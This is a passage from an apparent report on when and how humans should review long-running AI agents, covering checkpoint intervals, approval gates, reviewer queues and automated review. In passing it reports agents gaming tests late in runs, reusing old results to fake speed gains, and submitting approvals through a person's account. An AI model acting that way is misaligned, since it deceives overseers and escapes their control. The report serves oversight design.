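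The number of checkpoints needed falls quickly as agents become more reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, the program paused at nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of being correct, but only at the end when the chance was 99%.

### When errors come late

Wrong turns may be more likely later in a run, since gaming usually began after the midpoint in the studies that looked at it. If r quadruples in the second half of the run, from 0.05 to 0.2, the best interval between checkpoints halves, from two hours to one. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a task with a cluster of unreliable steps, their program likewise placed more pauses within the cluster.

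Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They prove that if each review takes more effort than the last, because there is more work to inspect, the gaps between reviews should stay the same or grow. If the effort rises fast enough, all the reviews should come at the very start. If reviewing takes no effort, the gaps should be almost equal.

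In the tests, language models played the agent, the human reviewer and the judge. In one experiment, the agent built 10 web pages, each in 10 stages with three reviews.

| Reviews after stages | Review cost | Quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 24 | 6.58 |

The burden of review is measured here by adding up the stage numbers at which reviews happen, so later reviews count as a greater burden by definition. The difference in quality between the two best schedules is small enough that it could be due to chance. In a second experiment, on writing parts of research papers, all the schedules with reviews scored between 4.86 and 5.06, compared with 3.93 without any. The main reason to review early is therefore the lower burden, though leaving all three reviews until the end also scored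 noticeably worse on the web pages.

Luo and Ding's proof assumes that the agent drifts from what the person wants at the same speed after every review, early or late. Late gaming breaks this assumption. The interval formula can account for both effects because it depends on the ratio of review time (c) to error rate (r). If errors become four times as common but reviews also take four times as long, the best interval is still two hours.

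The analyst can keep late reviews short by looking only at what has changed since the last one. In Zhou and colleagues' study, each confirmation took 38% less time at intermediate pauses than at the end, because people had fewer steps to consider. But reviewing only the changes could miss gradual drift, so the analyst should still compare the current result with the original request.

Automatic checks take even less time, so they can run more often. If a check takes a hundredth as long as a human review, the best interval between checks is a tenth as long, or 12 minutes instead of two hours. Sun and colleagues set a similarly low threshold for an agent's review of its own results, which is due at the end of a response once the session has included 10 tool calls or five minutes of execution.

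### When more reviews make each one worse

Following the formula can do harm if frequent reviews make people less careful. Suppose reviews two hours apart catch half of all errors (p = 0.5). The formula gives a shorter interval of 1.15 hours, which would reduce the time lost from 0.20 to 0.17 hours per hour of the run. But if the more frequent reviews lower p to 0.4, the time lost goes back up to 0.20 hours.

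If p falls further, to 0.3, the formula gives a shorter interval of about 50 minutes. More frequent reviews could make the analyst skim more, and if p then falls to 0.2, the interval drops to 40 minutes. Someone who follows the formula mechanically would keep adding reviews and get less from each.

In the extreme case, halving the interval between reviews also halves p. It then takes twice as many reviews to catch an error, so the agent keeps working from the error for at least as long as before, and the analyst spends twice as much time reviewing.

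There is some evidence that attention falls with repeated check-ins. The paid testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (Powers and Scerbo, 2023) found that undergraduates interrupted while planning a trip spent less time on the third interruption than on the first two. Neither study involved check-ins hours apart, which may be enough spacing to avoid this problem.

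Very long intervals could also lower p, because they leave more to read at each review. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that quick scans of longer, more complex runs let subtle errors through. If the analyst notices that reviews have become a formality, it would be better to hold fewer of them and test something specific at each.

### Which actions need a gate

An approval gate needs a different rule because the loss comes from one action instead of accumulating over time. A review is worthwhile when:

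chance the action is wrong × chance the reviewer catches it × loss if it goes ahead > cost of the review

Suppose the agent is wrong about 2% of the time and a reviewer catches 80% of its mistakes. Recovering from the mistaken deletion of a production table would take 40 hours of work, while undoing a mistaken edit in the project folder would take 12 minutes.

| Action | Calculation | Expected saving from a review |
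|---|---|---|
| Deleting the production table | 0.02 × 0.8 × 40 hours | 0.64 hours, or about 38 minutes |
| Making an easily undone edit | 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.2 hours | 0.0032 hours, or about 12 seconds |

If a review takes three minutes, the deletion clearly needs one and the edit doesn't. With these probabilities, a checkpoint saves time on average whenever a mistake would waste more than about three hours.

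These numbers are also illustrative, but the deletion would need a gate even if the agent were much more reliable than assumed here. If it were wrong only once in 500 deletions, a review would still save nearly four minutes on average. At the original error rate, even a much worse reviewer, who refused only 13.6% of bad deletions (the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands), would save about six and a half minutes.

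Requiring approval for the edits as well would add reading time and could make the analyst less likely to catch a mistaken deletion. If that chance fell from 80% to 70%, each deletion review would save almost five fewer minutes. An automatic classifier, such as the one in auto mode, can handle many of the actions between checkpoints with little overhead.

Any time the agent spends waiting for a review counts against the time the review saves. If the agent sat idle for five hours until the analyst answered, it would lose far more than the 38 minutes saved, which is another reason to let it continue with other work.

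The loss should include harm to everyone affected, such as the team that uses the table for its reconciliation. Some losses, such as a leak of private data, are hard to express in hours. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy. This is sensible for production deletions because it doesn't require anyone to estimate a small probability correctly.

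### How much to review at once

The analyst could review the whole plan, one phase of the work or a single action. Checking in after each phase usually works best because each phase should produce something the analyst can test. For example, the analyst can check whether a rewritten query returns the same figures as the old one, but a single edit halfway through the rewrite may not even run.

Developers also seem to prefer checkpoints at milestones. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers split large tasks into smaller ones partly to make the agent's intermediate results easier to understand.

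Many deployed systems do much less work between checkpoints. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 systems, 68% of which ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened. With an intervention every 10 steps, the median SWE-Marathon run of 2,347 steps would need about 235 interventions.

Phases can also make it faster to find where an error began. Zhou and colleagues suggest grouping steps so that people can check the larger groups first. If the analyst can tell whether the report was still correct at a given step, they can check the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the first error, and so on. This takes about 12 checks for 2,347 steps. It works for errors that persist, such as a missing column, but less well for gradual drift, which may have no clear first step.

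One disadvantage of phases is that they vary in length. Young noticed the same problem with saving work only at the end of a step, and treated the calculated interval as a target that people wouldn't always meet exactly. The analyst could likewise aim for a check-in every two hours but move it by up to half an hour to match the end of a phase. If no phase has ended by then, the harness should pause the run anyway, because the agent may be stuck.

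### When to interrupt the person

The analyst will probably be doing something else when the agent reaches the end of a phase. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), studied how the timing of interruptions affects people. They had 16 students edit documents, summarise videos and search the web, and interrupted them with a short question about a news story. Some interruptions came between subtasks, such as just after the student had corrected a spelling mistake, and others came during a subtask.

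People found the interruptions between subtasks less annoying and frustrating. Annoyance was 56% higher when the question came at the moments the researchers had predicted would be worst. However, timing did not significantly affect how long people took to finish their own tasks.

The likely reason, according to Bailey and Konstan (2006), is that people free up mental resources when they finish one task and haven't yet committed them to the next. The size of the subtask also matters. In Powers and Scerbo's study, interruptions between major parts of the trip-planning task had little effect, while those between smaller steps made people slower to resume and increased their mental workload.

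These studies concern boundaries in the person's own work, and the agent's phases usually won't end at those boundaries. The harness could prepare the check-in when the agent finishes a phase, then wait to notify the analyst until they finish an email or leave a meeting. It should report urgent problems immediately.

### Fixed or adaptive schedules

On a fixed schedule, a run that is going well is reviewed as often as one that is failing. *Cadence*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), adjusts the interval between reviews as the agent works. Another language model first reviews a bug-fixing agent after five steps. If the run is going reasonably well, the reviewer gives advice and lengthens the interval by two steps, up to 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the reviewer rejects the next step, makes the agent try again and resets the interval to five steps.

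The researchers compared this with fixed schedules on 300 tasks, using the same reviewing model and the same kinds of intervention.

| Schedule | Average reviews per task | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 12.5 | 45.7% |
| Every 5 steps | 8.0 | 42.0% |
| Every 7 steps | 5.1 | 33.3% |
| Adaptive | 5.9 | 42.3% |

The adaptive schedule did as well as reviewing every five steps, with about a quarter fewer reviews. The agent fixed a few more bugs with reviews every three steps, but that difference could be due to chance. Without any reviews, it fixed only 17% of the bugs.

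An earlier test with a simpler reviewer helps explain the result. On tasks the agent could solve alone, it succeeded at least 88% of the time no matter how often the reviewer checked its work. On tasks it could not solve alone, success fell from 24% when the reviewer checked every three steps to 14% when it checked every 15.

These numbers don't transfer directly to people, who, unlike a model, may get bored after 12 reviews. A more serious problem with using this method to catch gaming is that an agent gaming a test appears to be making good progress. An adaptive schedule may therefore leave longer gaps between reviews just as the agent begins to cheat. The analyst's agent could have several good reviews before hour six and then go unsupervised for the rest of the run. Setting a maximum interval between reviews limits this risk.

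The agent can also help decide when it needs a review. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) combines the agent's requests for review with an adaptive schedule, though the reviewer is again a language model.

Hedwig, a coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, adapts its checkpoints to the developer. It records which actions the developer approves, rejects or corrects, and how carefully they review changes. It then uses features such as the size of a change and past rejections of similar ones to decide whether to go ahead silently, go ahead and flag the action for later, or stop and ask. Developers can also set strict rules, which Hedwig's software enforces however much they trust the agent.

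The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total. A language model acting as judge decided that four of the changes needed a check-in with an imaginary cautious developer. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others. Claude Code stopped for only two of the four, despite having written instructions to ask about such changes. For a permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still stopped four times and Claude Code never did.

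This was a single run with invented developer histories, and Shukla and colleagues haven't yet tested Hedwig with users. Claude Code also started without the 20 past decisions that Hedwig had learned from, and the researchers didn't count its ordinary permission prompts.

An agent that learns from approvals could also end up checking in too rarely. Hedwig takes an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a typical user would meet this threshold, even one who approves without reading. Hedwig also records how carefully people review, which might reduce this problem, but it doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible. Gates on irreversible actions should therefore stay fixed, even if other check-ins adapt.

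### A schedule for the sales report

For the analyst's eight-hour run, these considerations suggest the following schedule:

| When | Checkpoint | What happens | Why then |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent has read the code and database structure | Plan approval | The analyst checks what the agent will leave out, and adds the column comparison and the test sale | A misread goal is already visible and takes minutes to correct |
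| After each change to the report's code | Automatic check | The harness compares every column and adds a test sale on a small copy of the database; a failure pauses the run | The check is cheap and could catch reused results within minutes |
| Around hour 2, at the end of a phase | Check-in | The analyst tests the first rewritten query and answers any waiting questions | Later work will build on this query |
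| Around hour 4, at the end of a phase | Check-in | The analyst asks what ideas remain and confirms that the report must use current sales | The agent is running out of honest ways to reach the target |
| Around hour 6, or as soon as the running time drops sharply | Check-in | The analyst traces where the figures come from | A sudden improvement could be a breakthrough or a shortcut |
| Before any change to the production database | Approval gate | The analyst sees who uses the table and whether a backup exists; no answer means no | A mistake could cost days and affect other teams |
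| Before the new report replaces the old one | Approval gate | The analyst runs a test the agent hasn't seen, such as a night with late returns | Other people will start relying on the figures |

The two-hour interval comes from the illustrative values of c and r. It is optimal only if every review catches the error, but if reviews caught the error 80% of the time, its total overhead would be only 2% higher than that of the best interval.

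If wrong turns become four times as common in the second half of the run, the formula would give a check-in interval of one hour. But if the automatic checks catch three quarters of the late errors, the rate of uncaught errors returns to 0.05 per hour, and the analyst can keep the two-hour interval.

The check-in at hour six might fall just before the agent starts reusing old results. In that case, the automatic test sale should expose the problem, and the drop in running time should bring the analyst back early. If both fail, the analyst can still find the problem before the report goes live, though the agent will have wasted nearly two hours.

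The analyst can also adapt the schedule during the run. If a check-in reveals a serious misunderstanding, the next one should come an hour later, to confirm that the agent has changed direction. Even if a check-in goes well, the gap to the next one shouldn't exceed two hours, because early successful queries are weak evidence of what the agent will do when it runs out of ideas.

An analyst who has time for only one check-in should keep the one at hour four. By then the agent has results to test, and the analyst can rule out old data before the agent is likely to try it.

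## What do checkpoints cost in time, throughput and autonomy?

Checkpoints take little time when an analyst supervises only one agent. The three check-ins in the schedule take six minutes each, so they use 18 minutes of the analyst's day. They also lengthen the run by 18 minutes if the analyst answers at once, and by more if the analyst is busy, asleep or supervising other agents.

Checkpoints have four separate costs:

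- The reviewer spends time reading, testing and answering.
- The agent sits idle until the answer comes.
- Extra tests, checks and explanations use computation.
- The person holds up work that the agent would have done correctly alone. If the agent is wrong about 2% of the time, 49 out of 50 approvals delay an action that was fine.

Reducing one drawback of checkpoints can worsen another. For example, an agent that keeps working while it waits for an answer loses no time, but it wastes computation if the answer sends it in a different direction.

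### One reviewer with many agents

Suppose each agent needs a six-minute review every two hours. One agent takes up 5% of the reviewer's time, so 20 agents take up all of it. The reviewer could keep up with 19 if their requests came at even intervals. But agents finish phases and run into problems at unpredictable times, so requests bunch together and some have to wait.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies a standard queueing model to requests like these. The model assumes that they arrive at random and that review times vary randomly around an average. For one reviewer, the average time from a request to its answer is:

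W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of reviews the person can complete per hour, and λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour. With six-minute reviews, μ is 10. Fifteen agents send 7.5 requests per hour, so W is 1/(10 − 7.5) hours, or 24 minutes, including the six-minute review.

| Agents | Share of the reviewer's time | Average time to an answer | Time that three check-ins add to a run |
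|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 8 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 50% | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 24 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 20 | 100% | The queue keeps growing | No limit |

The model's estimated wait is too high if agents stop while they queue, because a stopped agent sends no new requests. The corrected average wait is about 14 minutes for 15 agents and 21 minutes for 19. Three check-ins then add about 43 minutes to each run with 15 agents, instead of 72. The agents still lose working time while they wait, so 19 agents get through about as much work as 16 that never stop.

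The model also assumes that the reviewer does nothing else. A reviewer who can spend only half the day on reviews reaches the limit at 10 agents.

Uneven review times make the queue longer even if the average stays the same. If nine reviews in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 42 because the agent's work needs correcting, the average is still six minutes. But in the original model with 15 agents, a request then waits an average of 45 minutes before its review starts, compared with nine minutes if every review takes exactly six. *Queue & AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI-assisted work in general, where AI can reduce the average human time per task and still increase waiting because the few tasks that go wrong take so long to fix.

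Each request also delays the other agents. With 15 agents in the original model, one extra review delays the agent that asks for it by an average of 24 minutes and the others by a combined 72 minutes. An agent that considers only its own wait will therefore ask too often. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) recommends coordinating questions centrally and charging for the attention each question uses. It also recommends letting agents keep working after they ask, and withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves.

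A checkpoint is also useless if the answer comes too late to undo the action, as *SARC* points out. Suppose an agent will delete a table unless someone objects within 10 minutes. With 15 agents, about half of such requests would still be in the queue when the time ran out. The analyst would need either far fewer agents or a gate that holds the deletion until someone answers.

### What happens overnight

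Suppose the analyst approves the plan at 5 pm and goes home. Without check-ins, the agent would finish at 1 am. With a check-in at hour two, it stops at 7 pm, waits 14 hours, and finishes after 3 pm the next day. The analyst wouldn't have used the report before 9 am, so the check-in delays its use by about six working hours.

If 15 agents have each stopped with one question by the time the reviewer arrives in the morning, the reviewer needs 90 minutes to answer them all, and the agents wait another 48 minutes on average.

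According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), four of the five harnesses tested wait for approval with no time limit. A harness could instead refuse the action after a set time, which lets the agent move on but makes the decision for the person. It could also send one reminder, though the agent may still wait all night.

Refusing a deletion is safe, but refusal doesn't answer a question such as whether the report may use older sales data. The analyst could avoid much of the problem by starting the run in the morning, or by answering likely questions in the plan and letting the agent continue overnight if automatic checks pass.

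### Waiting for review in practice

The best field data on waiting concern pull requests, which people usually review when the work is finished. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

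Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the end of the process than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the surge, the slowest 10% of changes that received written comments from a person took more than about 63 hours from start to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

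The company kept up mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests. Developers didn't revert a larger share of changes than before, but many faults never lead to a revert.

Manji also recorded that the median time from opening a change to merging it at Bashi AI rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours after the company tightened its approval rule. The rule may not be the main cause, because the company also reorganised its tests, began merging changes one at a time and had a large backlog.

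When an approval is tied to an exact version, later edits cancel it. In the same records, this happened on 84 of 332 changes, and nearly all of those changes needed approval again. For 29 of the 106 cancelled approvals, the edit only brought the change up to date with the main code. One engineer described approving an unchanged piece of work again as "close to zero effort", but the work still has to wait for someone to approve it.

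Automated reviewers respond much faster than human ones. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the first AI review typically arrives within one to five minutes. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes, while those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Human review doesn't account for the whole difference, because some of those comments came from software and difficult changes probably attract more comments.

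### What extra checking costs the agent

Detailed plans also make the agent's own work slower and more expensive. When Felder and colleagues had agents carry out the accepted plans, the Waypoint runs on average took 45% longer than those from the ordinary plan modes (21.7 minutes compared with 15.0) and cost 26% more ($4.15 compared with $3.29).

Some of this went into better checking. The Waypoint runs added an average of 7.6 test cases, compared with 3.3 in the ordinary runs. No Waypoint run broke an existing test, while two of the 16 ordinary runs did. The Waypoint agents also kept more of the commitments that reviewers had added. However, the Waypoint plans left 49 criteria for a person to judge, about three per plan, and nobody judged them in the study. In real use, judging them would add to the reviewer's time.

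The person's time probably costs more than the computation. Plan review with Waypoint took about 10 minutes longer, or about $10 of a developer's time at $60 an hour, while the extra computation cost 86 cents. Computation would cost more in a run of several hours, but the analyst should still be willing to pay for many automatic tests if they save one human review.

### Where human attention is worth most

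Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

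The model also rated how well each person seemed to understand the task. Claude typically took about five actions after a novice's prompt and about 12 after an expert's. In comparable sessions, novices achieved success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher.

These results suggest that people's attention helps most when they are deciding what the work is for and how to recognise a good result. For the analyst, spending 10 minutes defining "the same figures" should help more than spending them approving changes to a query.

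But the study can't show that expertise causes longer chains of action or better results. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a session that went well could make someone look more expert. Experts may also choose different tasks. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the person's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with only 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% without the controls.

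How people and the agent split the decisions doesn't show how much each decision mattered either. A session starts with a person's request, so people would make many of the planning decisions even if they made them badly. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which is closer to an agent working alone overnight.

The long chains of action don't mean that people should step in less, either. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) observed 19 developers using an agent on 33 real software issues. Those who worked through an issue in stages succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole issue at once. But the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current agents need much less help with tasks of that size.

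### Should automated review replace people?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that teams should stop requiring a person to review most changes. Someone reading hundreds of lines of code is unlikely to find a subtle error, and may approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass. Human review then adds delay without much assurance, and the delay grows as agents write more code. Monperrus would have a separate agent review each change and call in a person only when that agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

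The strongest practical support comes from Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Vercel, a web hosting company, uses a language model to sort changes to one of its largest projects by risk. People still review changes to areas such as payments, security and infrastructure, while an agent approves low-risk changes such as styling and documentation. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Merging also began to peak in the evening instead of the afternoon, which suggests that finished work had been waiting for reviewers.

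Engineers reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review and two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. The only failed release that caused an incident was one the model had marked as high-risk and a person had approved. People also reached large, high-risk changes after 9 hours instead of 24.7.

This is good evidence for dropping mandatory review of changes that rarely cause trouble. It is weak evidence about harder work, because people reviewed those changes. Engineers could also request a review of any change, and may have done so for the ones that worried them. A wrong figure in a report could also go unnoticed for months without anyone reverting it.

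The main argument for keeping human reviewers is that they know things the agent doesn't. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on projects' instruction files for agents. Even with access to the whole project, they raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised. AI reviewers do much better on code. The paper cites one benchmark where single tools found 20% to 32% of the problems and four tools together found 41.5%, and another where the best tool found 73% to 77%. A plan is more like an instruction file than like code, so plan approval may be one of the worst places to replace a person.

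*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) similarly found that human reviewers more often ask what a change is meant to do and point to relevant parts of the project. Monperrus would keep human review where a change depends on requirements that no agent has seen. That exception covers the analyst's missing columns. The analyst should write the requirement down so that software can compare every column, but someone first has to notice that the requirement is missing, and reading the plan is an easy way to do that.

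Accountability is a weaker reason to have people approve everything. Monperrus accepts that an automated approval can leave nobody responsible for the harm it causes, and would keep a named person for regulated code. But requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that anyone took responsibility, since an agent was able to submit approvals through Manji's account. Vercel found that 52% of its earlier human approvals had no documentation, whereas its model now records a reason for each risk rating. A manager could take responsibility for the rule for which changes skip review, if someone regularly checks how well it works.

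Errors that no test covers are a stronger reason to keep some human review. A second agent may miss the same errors as the first, particularly if both run on similar models. Monperrus suggests using several different models and training them to admit uncertainty, which should help, but not if every reviewer receives the same incomplete request. Human reviewers can miss these errors too, so they need to try something the agent hasn't tested.

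An agent needs less approval during its work when its changes can be undone. If it can change only a test copy, the analyst doesn't need to approve each edit. Auto mode also refused many more dangerous commands than paid testers did. But restoring the old report wouldn't undo a decision the sales team had made from wrong figures, so the final approval should stay.

Teams haven't settled on one approach. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026 in a sample of public projects. The share rose at the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied. These trends also depend on how review is defined, for example on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

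Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges, while engineers decide what the code should do and are responsible for final approval. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Claude checks style and tests and looks for bugs, and people review code when it calls for their subject expertise.

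A similar division would greatly help someone supervising 15 agents. If automatic checks could safely replace two of the three check-ins in each run, the agents would send a third as many requests. The average wait for an answer would fall from 24 minutes to eight, so check-ins would add eight minutes to each run instead of 72. The reviewer would also have more time to test each result.
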